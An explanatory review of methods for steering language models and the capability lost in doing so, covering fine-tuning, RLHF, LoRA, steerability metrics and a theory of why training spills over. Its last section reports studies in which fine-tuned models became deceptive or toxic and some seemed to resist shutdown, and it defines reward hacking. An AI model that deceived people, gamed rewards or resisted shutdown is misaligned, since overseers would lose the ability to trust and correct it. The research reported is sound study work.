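# Steering language models without losing capability: why it is hard and which methods exist

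## What it means to steer a language model, and what can be lost

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Steering a model means making its behaviour follow what a user or developer asks for, whether by writing a prompt, training the model further (fine-tuning) or altering its internal computation while it runs. Steerability is how closely the behaviour matches the request. People who deploy models usually want one specific change without side effects, which are any changes they did not ask for. Avoiding side effects is often harder than making the change, because the same internal machinery produces a model's tone, its arithmetic and its adherence to formatting rules.

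Fine-tuning is an attractive way to make a company's customer assistant answer briefly and in the house tone. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, needed only 100 examples to give a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, a conversational tone for voice applications, and the result beat a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation). But fine-tuning can also make a model worse at mathematics. When Mai (2025), in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, fine-tuned a model of the same family and size on 2,000 general instructions with sample answers, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 33.5% to 3.7%. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, barely changed.

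A small study of one small model cannot establish how large the effect usually is. *InstructReplay* (2026), which tested 60 fine-tuned models, offers a plausible account of how it arises. The training answers were short facts about a domain and averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to a general instruction averaged about 340 tokens. After training, the models gave shorter answers elsewhere too, and those whose answers had shrunk more tended to lose more accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check (rank correlation 0.77). On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of answers from which the scoring program could extract no result rose from 6% to 45%. A model that gives a one-line answer skips the written working that multi-step problems need, and it may also omit the final line that the scoring program looks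 for. A lower score can therefore mean that the model has lost an ability or only that it no longer displays it, and although both hurt the user, they need different remedies.

Large models can also lose capability when companies customize them. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra et al., 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that Google trained on roughly a trillion tokens of its internal engineering data. The first attempt continued training from the finished pretrained model, and its score on competitive programming fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. Mixing in some of the original training data and starting from an earlier checkpoint raised the score to 12.0%. In a blind trial with 29,000 developers, the final model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn than the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the code that developers accepted from it survived into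 final submissions 17% more often. But it scored 0.94 times the standard model's result on a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, 0.99 times on a harder private set and 0.84 times on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

### Instructions, hard constraints and lasting traits

"Control" covers several things that researchers measure differently. An instruction in a prompt, such as "explain this to a ten-year-old", applies to one conversation and doesn't change the model. Whether the answer complies is usually a matter of judgement, and partial compliance has some value.

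A hard constraint allows no partial credit. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." A constraint is verifiable if a short program can check it. Such constraints are difficult because the model must satisfy them throughout its answer while also doing another task. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested eight models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematics, using problems with a formatting rule attached. The share of correct solutions was 65.0%, up from 40.6% for the models before this fine-tuning, but the score for obeying the rule fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. In one case, the model worked out a polynomial remainder correctly but wrote a capital R, although the prompt required lowercase throughout.

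A lasting trait is a disposition that should show in every conversation without anyone asking for it, such as warmth, caution or a house style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on real conversations whose answers they had rewritten to sound warmer. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. GSM8K scores held, so a developer who checked only mathematics would have missed the increase. Training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style did no comparable harm, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors. In the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that asking for warmth in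 a system prompt produced similar losses, but smaller and less consistent ones.

Training a model towards a trait makes the trait harder to change by prompting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards the "thinking" or the "feeling" end of a well-known personality questionnaire, then prompted them to act the opposite way. In one task, the models chose between options resembling slot machines, some with a shorter record of past rewards. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the option with the shorter record 74.3% of the time, and the "feeling" version 31.3%. Prompting the "feeling" version to be "thinking" raised its rate to 66.3%, compared with 78.6% for the original under the same prompt.

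Yet installing the trait had little effect on these models' capability. Of 24 accuracy changes on three capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points, and the largest drop was 2.25 points. With personality prompts, the largest drop was 5.65 points. So although installing a trait often reduces capability, it does not always do so.

### How a model is made, and where steering acts

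Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

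Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output and that stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular input on the way to its next token. A prompt changes only the activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and can therefore change the activations on every later input, including inputs that look nothing like the training examples.

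Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes straight after pretraining. The model imitates given example answers: for a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula treats every token alike. It pushes up the probability of the correct fact, and equally of the example's length, layout and turns of phrase.

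Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it has written itself. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score $r$. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model's training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with larger numbers closer to 1, so the loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. RL then makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical result is right or a program passes its tests. Either kind of reward can rise without the answers getting better, which researchers call reward hacking.

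Much fine-tuning, including most of the experiments on smaller models, uses a shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose a weight matrix $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 1,000,000 entries. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two smaller matrices, $A$ with 1,000 rows and 10 columns and $B$ with 10 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 20,000 entries. The layer then computes with $W + AB$. Removing the adapter (the pair $A$ and $B$) restores the base model exactly, as *ReasonCACHE* (2026) stresses.

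A model can still lose capability while a LoRA adapter is switched on, even though removing the adapter reverses the change. Mai's model lost its ability to do arithmetic when trained with a variant of LoRA that stores $W$ at lower precision. Ibrahim and colleagues also used LoRA for the four warm models with public weights, training on only 3,667 pairs of messages.

### How far a model has moved, and at what price

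The usual measure of how much training has changed a model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose the old model gives two answers with probability 50% each, and the new one gives them with 90% and 10%. The divergence from old to new is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. The divergence from new to old is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$.

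The order matters because the divergence is an average weighted by the probabilities of the distribution named first. If the new model dropped the second answer altogether, the divergence from old to new would be infinite, while the divergence from new to old would be only 0.69. A penalty on divergence from old to new is therefore severe when a model stops saying things it used to say. RLHF normally penalises the divergence from new to old, which a developer can estimate from the new model's own samples. The old model, frozen for comparison, is called the reference model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of training the reward grew roughly with the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain in reward would take about four times the divergence.

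Divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not what changed. Two training methods can fit the same examples equally well and still produce different models, because the examples determine only a small part of a model's behaviour. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a result for an idealised classifier that starts out perfect on an old task and equally likely to answer in either of two styles. A teacher then demonstrates a new task. Every demonstration is correct, but the teacher favours one style more strongly for one class of answer than for the other. Under SFT, the classifier picks up the style, and that drift causes errors on the old task. Under RL on its own samples, its style doesn't change and it makes no errors. The proof assumes conditions that no real training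 run meets, so it shows that correct examples can cause harm, but not how often they do.

In this literature, forgetting means that a model scores lower after further training on tasks it could do before. Tang and colleagues measured an average fall of 33.2 points on general abilities across 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, 16 of which used popular public downloads. They trained three further models themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals. When given "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model replies with an estimate of carbohydrate content. The original models recognised that an input had nothing to do with food 98.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned ones.

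A method's quality thus depends on two numbers, and often neither of two models is better on both. In the mathematics experiment described above, the original models got 40.6% of solutions right and scored 50.1% on formatting, while the fine-tuned models got 65.0% and 21.3%. A model at 40% and 20% would be worse than either. The trade-off frontier is the set of results that remain after all such inferior options are removed, and on it you can't gain more control without losing more capability. A better method moves the frontier outwards. When Tang and colleagues had the original model write the final version from the fine-tuned model's answer, the scores were 64.0% for mathematics and 45.8% for formatting, one point lower and 24.5 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared methods in the same way, plotting the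 reward gained against the abilities lost.

### Early history: the alignment tax, 2021–2022

The term in Lin and colleagues' title belongs to the first attempts to turn base models into assistants. An alignment tax is capability lost through training a model to behave as wanted. In 2021 Askell, Bai and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Ouyang and colleagues then met the tax at OpenAI while making InstructGPT out of GPT-3 by SFT followed by RLHF. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but RLHF lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag and on translation from French. Their remedy was to keep rehearsing pretraining text during RL, by maximising

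$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

The $\beta$ term is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT version, and the $\gamma$ term rewards it for predicting ordinary text. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though DROP, SQuAD and translation scores still lagged. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD.

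A month later Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that the alignment tax depended on model size. After RLHF, their small models declined severely across a range of benchmarks, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and held steady when it did. Part of that improvement may have come from comparing them with raw base models, which had never learned to answer questions. A model that is already a capable assistant has less to gain from further training and more to lose. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that even the 70-billion-parameter assistant Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost average performance after fine-tuning on each of the public datasets compared, with the steepest falls in mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

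## How steerability and its side effects are measured

Someone who steers a model needs to know how far its behaviour moved in the requested direction and what else changed. One overall score can't show both. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately for text rewriting, such as making a text easier to read or more formal.

### Requests and outputs as points in a space

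Their framework places every text in a space with one axis for each attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. A text with reading difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.5 is the point (0.6, 0.5). A request involves three points: the original text $z_0$, the target $z^*$ the user wants, and the model's output $\hat{z}$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between output and target, $\|z^* - \hat{z}\|$.

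Suppose a user wants reading difficulty lowered from 0.6 to 0.3 and formality kept at 0.5, and the model returns a text with difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.7. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$. This doesn't reveal that most of the error lies in formality, which should have stayed the same. Chang and colleagues therefore split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. If $u$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from $z_0$ to $z^*$, and $e = z^* - \hat{z}$, then

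$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|e - (e \cdot u)\,u\|}{\|\hat{z} - z_0\|}.$$

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change. If a user asks for a drop of 0.3 and the model stops 0.1 short, miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33. Returning the text unchanged gives a value of 1. A value above 1 means the model moved the text in the wrong direction or overshot by more than the requested change.

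Orthogonality is the sideways error divided by the total distance the text moved. The text in the example moved 0.2 down in difficulty and 0.2 up in formality, a distance of 0.28, so its orthogonality is 0.2/0.28 ≈ 0.71. Despite the name, high values are bad. Orthogonality equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions, here 45 degrees, so it doesn't measure how far the text moved. A light edit and a complete rewrite get the same score if they move the text in the same direction.

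### The rewriting test and its results

Chang and colleagues measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so that a high error couldn't be the fault of an unreliable judge. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a text suits:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

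On the study's scale, 0 corresponds to grade 2.8 and 1 to grade 12.9. The user in the example wanted to go from about grade 9 to grade 6 and got grade 7. The formulas are only rough proxies for what readers perceive. When Llama 3.1 8B judged which of two versions was harder to read, more formal and so on, it agreed with the formulas on 67% to 84% of pairs, depending on the attribute.

The main test had 2,048 requests, pairing each of 64 source texts (news articles, Reddit posts, fiction and plot summaries) with 32 targets. Every target changed three attributes and left the fourth alone. A template turned each target into a prompt, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because no model could infer an exact number from such words, the researchers scored the outputs in the same coarse steps. The prompts included an instruction to change nothing else, even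 if the writing became awkward.

The models included Llama 3, Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. But orthogonality was high in every model family. The best Llama model had a median of 0.718, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

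A text can change in the wrong direction without a side effect in the ordinary sense. If a user asks for a text to become longer and more formal in equal measure and it only becomes longer, the direction is 45 degrees off, although no other attribute has changed. Requests that don't mention formality give clearer evidence, because any change in formality is then a side effect. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was also higher when difficulty and formality were supposed to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they were supposed to move in the same direction (0.404).

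### What prompting, sampling and reinforcement learning changed

Better prompts mostly helped models make changes closer to the right size. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific editing advice and removing the instruction to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed close to 1 for many requests under every prompt the researchers tried, including one that had the model explain its edits first.

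Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one that scores best, reduced both kinds of error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model can therefore produce well-steered rewrites, but rarely on the first try. Each further doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then used RL with a LoRA adapter to make such rewrites more likely, giving higher rewards for smaller steering errors. They tried this only on Llama 3.1 8B, and each request named one of two attributes, difficulty or formality. The results are means over 1,024 requests on unseen texts, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

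| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before RL, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| RL rewarding low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| RL rewarding low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| RL rewarding low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

RL on the full steering error achieved a lower error than the best of 128 attempts, but it did not reduce orthogonality. The original model's orthogonality was low partly because it returned 13.2% of the texts word for word, which avoids side effects but ignores the request. The trained model never did this. It moved texts much further towards their targets, with about the same share of sideways movement. Rewarding only one component of the error made the other worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a miscalibration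 of 1.463, worse than leaving every text unchanged.

The researchers also report that RL made the two attributes easier to control independently. The gap in orthogonality between requests to move both in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap shrank mainly because scores for same-direction requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while those for opposite-direction requests barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

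In one example, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal and added chatty filler, which lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words. As a side effect, the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, though a reader might not find the chatty version harder. The framework measures side effects only on the attributes its designers chose, and these don't include whether a rewrite keeps the facts. The study discarded rewrites that had nothing to do with the original, but one that garbled a few details could still score perfectly.

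### An earlier measure based on personas

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked how far a prompt can shift a model's apparent personality. They put one or more statements typical of a trait, such as agreeableness, into the system prompt as principles to follow. They then showed the model other statements about the same trait and asked whether it would say them, yes or no. From the answers they estimated a profile $p$, a probability distribution over how strongly the model shows the trait on a scale from 0 to 1.

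The steerability index compares the profile before steering, $p$, with the profile after $k$ statements, $p_k^+$. For steering towards the trait it is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)},$$

where $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ are the profiles of a model that always answers in favour of the trait or always against it. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A second index does the same for steering away from the trait. A negative value means that the prompt backfired.

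The index is easier to follow if each profile is treated as a single number. A model that starts at 0.8 on agreeableness and rises to 0.9 has an upward index of 0.1. If opposite statements take it from 0.8 down to 0.3, its downward index is 0.5. Miehling and colleagues call the room available for movement the steering capacity. This model started only 0.2 below the maximum of 1, so its upward index could never exceed 0.2, however closely it followed the prompt.

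The main finding was that prompts steered models further away from the traits than towards them. With one statement, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them, and IBM's Granite 7B averaged 0.05 and 0.16. Part of the difference may reflect the models' starting points rather than any resistance to the prompt. More statements usually steered a model further, though the effect levelled off early in the more capable models.

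The indices can't detect side effects, because each statement in the dataset is labelled for only one trait. A prompt that made a model less agreeable and also less honest would get the same score as one that changed only agreeableness. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested 67 behaviours against one another in three open-weight models, using activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Side effects were common, and often steering behaviour A changed B but steering B did not change A in the same way. Testing a few traits that seem related to the target is therefore a poor way to catch side effects.

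Yes-or-no answers also only approximate how a model writes, as Miehling and colleagues acknowledge. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) had people steer the models instead. Participants had five attempts to make a model turn one headline into another without using the target headline's words. Human raters judged the results, and steerability was poor across the five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

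### What a single score hides

An average score over many requests can fail to describe any of them well. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B towards goals at three levels of detail, from a general aim such as showing enthusiasm to a specific one such as including the word "hooray". They scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the goal, on following the user's instruction and on fluency, then combined the three scores. DiffMean, a common form of activation steering, averaged 1.98, but it scored 2.76 on the general goals and 0.07 on the most specific. Prompting scored around 3 at every level.

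An average over inputs can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a vector strongly shifted behaviour on some inputs but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on others.

The choice of requests matters too. Benchmarks built from real conversations contain many requests to make a text longer and more formal, but few to make it shorter and more formal. A model can do well on them by following habits it already has, and the gap between 0.404 and 0.535 for Llama 3.3 70B shows what such a test would miss. A broader set of requests doesn't help if the scoring is narrow. For example, IFBench tests unusual constraints that a program can check, but it doesn't score the quality of the answer beyond those constraints.

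Capability tests that don't require the model to write can similarly miss damage to its writing. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, such as "humorous" and "evil", and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the answers. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For five of the six personas, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the written answers incoherent. IFEval scores fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, didn't reliably track the damage either.

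A likely reason is that a multiple-choice question requires only one short answer, whereas in a long answer every distorted token becomes part of the input for the next token. Researchers still rely on multiple-choice tests. For example, *MetaSteer* (2026) checks for lost capability by comparing the probabilities that the steered model assigns to the listed options, without having it generate any text.

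Multiple-choice tests sometimes reveal more damage from steering than tests of written answers do. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, a sharper fall than on two tests of written answers. The method was supposed to correct only tokens that looked dishonest, but it also altered harmless ones. Either kind of test can miss damage that the other detects, so both are needed to support a claim that steering left a model's capability intact.

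### Why one setting is not enough to compare methods

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, such as the size of the added vector or the weight of a penalty in training. Researchers therefore need to run each method at several strengths and compare the resulting trade-off frontiers. Suppose method A gives a trait score of 60 with coherence 85, and method B gives 75 with coherence 70. Neither is better on both measures. If increasing A's strength brings it to 75 with coherence 78, A is the better method at that level of control, but testing each method at only one strength would not have shown this.

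Frontiers can also cross, so that one method is better for light steering and the other for heavy steering. Izawa and colleagues met this often enough to call comparisons at a single threshold unstable. They set a minimum coherence $\tau$, 80 out of 100, and averaged the trait scores that a method can reach above it:

$$\frac{1}{c_{\max} - \tau} \int_{\tau}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\, dc.$$

Here $t(c)$ is the highest trait score the method achieves with coherence of at least $c$, and $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence all the compared methods can reach. The result is again a single number, which depends on $\tau$ but no longer on one arbitrary strength for each method.

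Another solution is to compare steering vectors at the same level of side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) runs each vector at six strengths, measures the side effect on 200 neutral sentences, and finds how much control each vector gives at a fixed level of side effect. The main result held when that level was varied from a quarter of its original value to four times it.

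An ordinary prompt has no adjustable strength, so it gives a single point on a plot of control against damage, while an adjustable method gives a curve. The adjustable method is clearly better if some setting gives more control than the prompt with no more damage. The result can depend on which kind of damage is measured. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew these curves for a wide range of methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found that the rankings changed from one side effect to another.

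## Why a small training update changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models sometimes gave toxic or deceptive answers to general questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and that training on secure code did not produce it. *TAME* (2026) notes that placing the same insecure code in an educational context also largely prevented the effect, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause.

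In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered as if it lived in the 19th century, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. They call this weird generalization. Answering as if it were the 19th century isn't malicious, so an explanation of spillover has to cover more than harmful training data.

How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on its training data. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), a replication by the research group FAR.AI, found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers around 2% of the time after training on insecure code, with most of the effect coming from two of the test questions. Harmful advice has a stronger effect. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained models to give wrong advice in a narrow field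 such as personal finance, and between 41% and 57% of test answers were misaligned, depending on the number of passes over the training data. Both groups counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, and FAR.AI also required a coherence score above 50.

Spillover can come from data that looks harmless. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a business-skills dataset that turned out, after Claude Opus 4.7's release, to have made the model more dishonest. They built an automated search for sets of about 150 question-and-answer pairs that read like ordinary training material but induce a chosen behaviour elsewhere. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including the 19th-century persona. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions apologises repeatedly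 when criticised. The search used only Qwen3 1.7B, but 72% of the sets also had their effect on all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

People are poor at predicting these effects. In one study, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and chose from eight behaviours. In 63% of trials they chose one that the data induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Some may also be less worrying than their labels suggest. Of the 64 datasets in the human study, 67% were classed as making the model resist shutdown, probably because the fine-tuned model engaged with questions about shutdown that the original had answered with stock disclaimers.

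### Why gradient descent doesn't keep a change local

A language model has billions of weights, so we might expect an update for one task to barely affect another. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) quantify this intuition in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If a behaviour depends on $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights, only about $d/n$ of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 such directions and a billion weights, that fraction is one millionth.

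Training updates aren't random, however. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and the training examples determine that direction. A model with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Let its output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2,$$

and suppose a developer wants the output at $(1,1)$ to rise by 1. Any changes to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that add up to 1 will do. Both weights affect the output at $(1,1)$ equally, so gradient descent changes them equally and stops at the update $(0.5, 0.5)$. This is the shortest update that fits, with length 0.71. It also raises the output at $(1,0)$ by 0.5, although that input was not in the training data. The update $(0,1)$ fits equally well and leaves $(1,0)$ alone, but it has length 1, and gradient descent never reaches it from this one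 example.

Gradient descent has an inductive bias toward the shortest update. The longer update is better only if the developer wants to keep the old output at $(1,0)$, which the training data didn't specify. It also changes the output at the input $(0,1)$ more, raising it by 1 instead of 0.5. If the developer adds $(1,0)$ with its old output as a second example, gradient descent finds the longer update, $(0,1)$.

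Penalising large updates doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the intended change along with the side effect. If training minimises the squared error plus the squared length of the update, the update is $(1/3, 1/3)$. The output at $(1,1)$ then rises by 0.67 and the output at $(1,0)$ by 0.33, so the side effect is still half the intended change.

### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, extends this argument from two weights to any smooth model. For each training example, the gradient of the model's output is the direction in weight space in which the output changes fastest. The tangent space of the training examples contains these directions and all their combinations. In the two-weight model, this space is the line through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

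What matters is how much movement within the tangent space disturbs other inputs. Awasthi and colleagues call their measure of this the tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$:

$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T,\ \|v\| = 1} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|J_x v\|^2\right].$$

Here $T$ is the tangent space, and $J_x v$ is the rate at which the output for input $x$ changes as the weights move in direction $v$. The average runs over the inputs whose behaviour should stay the same. Taking the minimum means looking for the direction that disturbs those inputs least. If even that direction disturbs them, spillover is unavoidable:

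$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2\right] \;\geq\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

The vector $r$ lists the errors on the training examples that fine-tuning has to remove, $\sigma$ is the most that a movement of length 1 can change the training outputs, and $c$ is a constant. In the two-weight model with $(1,0)$ as the only other input, $\gamma^2 = 0.5$, $\|r\| = 1$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{2}$. With $c = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.25, which equals the squared change in the output at $(1,0)$, $0.5^2$. If the other input were $(1,-1)$, the overlap would be zero and the output there would not change.

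The proof has three steps. First, removing errors of a given size requires moving the weights at least a certain distance. Second, as long as that distance is small, the gradients hardly change along the way, so nearly all the movement stays inside the tangent space. Third, because of the overlap, this movement changes outputs elsewhere. The proof assumes small updates, so keeping updates small does not prevent these changes.

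Awasthi and colleagues tested the prediction on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer, using artificial data. They pretrained each model on two groups of inputs, A and B, then fine-tuned it on a few inputs from A with changed target outputs and measured how much its outputs on B changed. The inputs in each group varied along six main directions, and the researchers controlled how many of these the groups shared. With 32 training examples, the average squared change on B in the attention model rose from about 0.006 when the groups shared no directions to about 0.149 when they shared all six. A penalty that kept the weights near their starting values reduced the change substantially, but it was still large when the groups shared many directions.

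Distance from the training examples alone does not protect an input from change. In a further test, the researchers spread group B over a wider range, so its inputs lay farther from A, and their outputs changed more. This is almost automatic in the linear model, since doubling an input doubles the change in its output. The result therefore offers little guidance on which prompts are at risk in a language model, where unrelated topics don't differ in scale like this.

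### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, but language models train on the log-probability of each token. It also assumes few training examples, and the bound weakens as their number grows. The two-weight model shows why. Suppose a second example requires the output at $(1,-1)$ to stay the same. Gradient descent still arrives at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and shifts the output at $(1,0)$ by 0.5. But the tangent space now covers the whole plane, including the direction $(0,1)$, which doesn't affect the output at $(1,0)$. The overlap and the bound both fall to zero, although the spillover is as large as before.

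The theorem requires the number of training examples, multiplied by the number of outputs for each, to be far smaller than the number of weights. This is a strict requirement for a language model, which outputs a score for every entry in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every token. If the answers in one of Ye and colleagues' sets of 150 examples averaged 100 tokens, the product would be 1.5 billion, close to the 1.7 billion weights of the model they trained. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that spillover must occur in the experiments on insecure code or bird names. Awasthi and colleagues present it as a plausible explanation that needs testing on real language models. The theorem also describes only how much outputs change, and a change can be an improvement.

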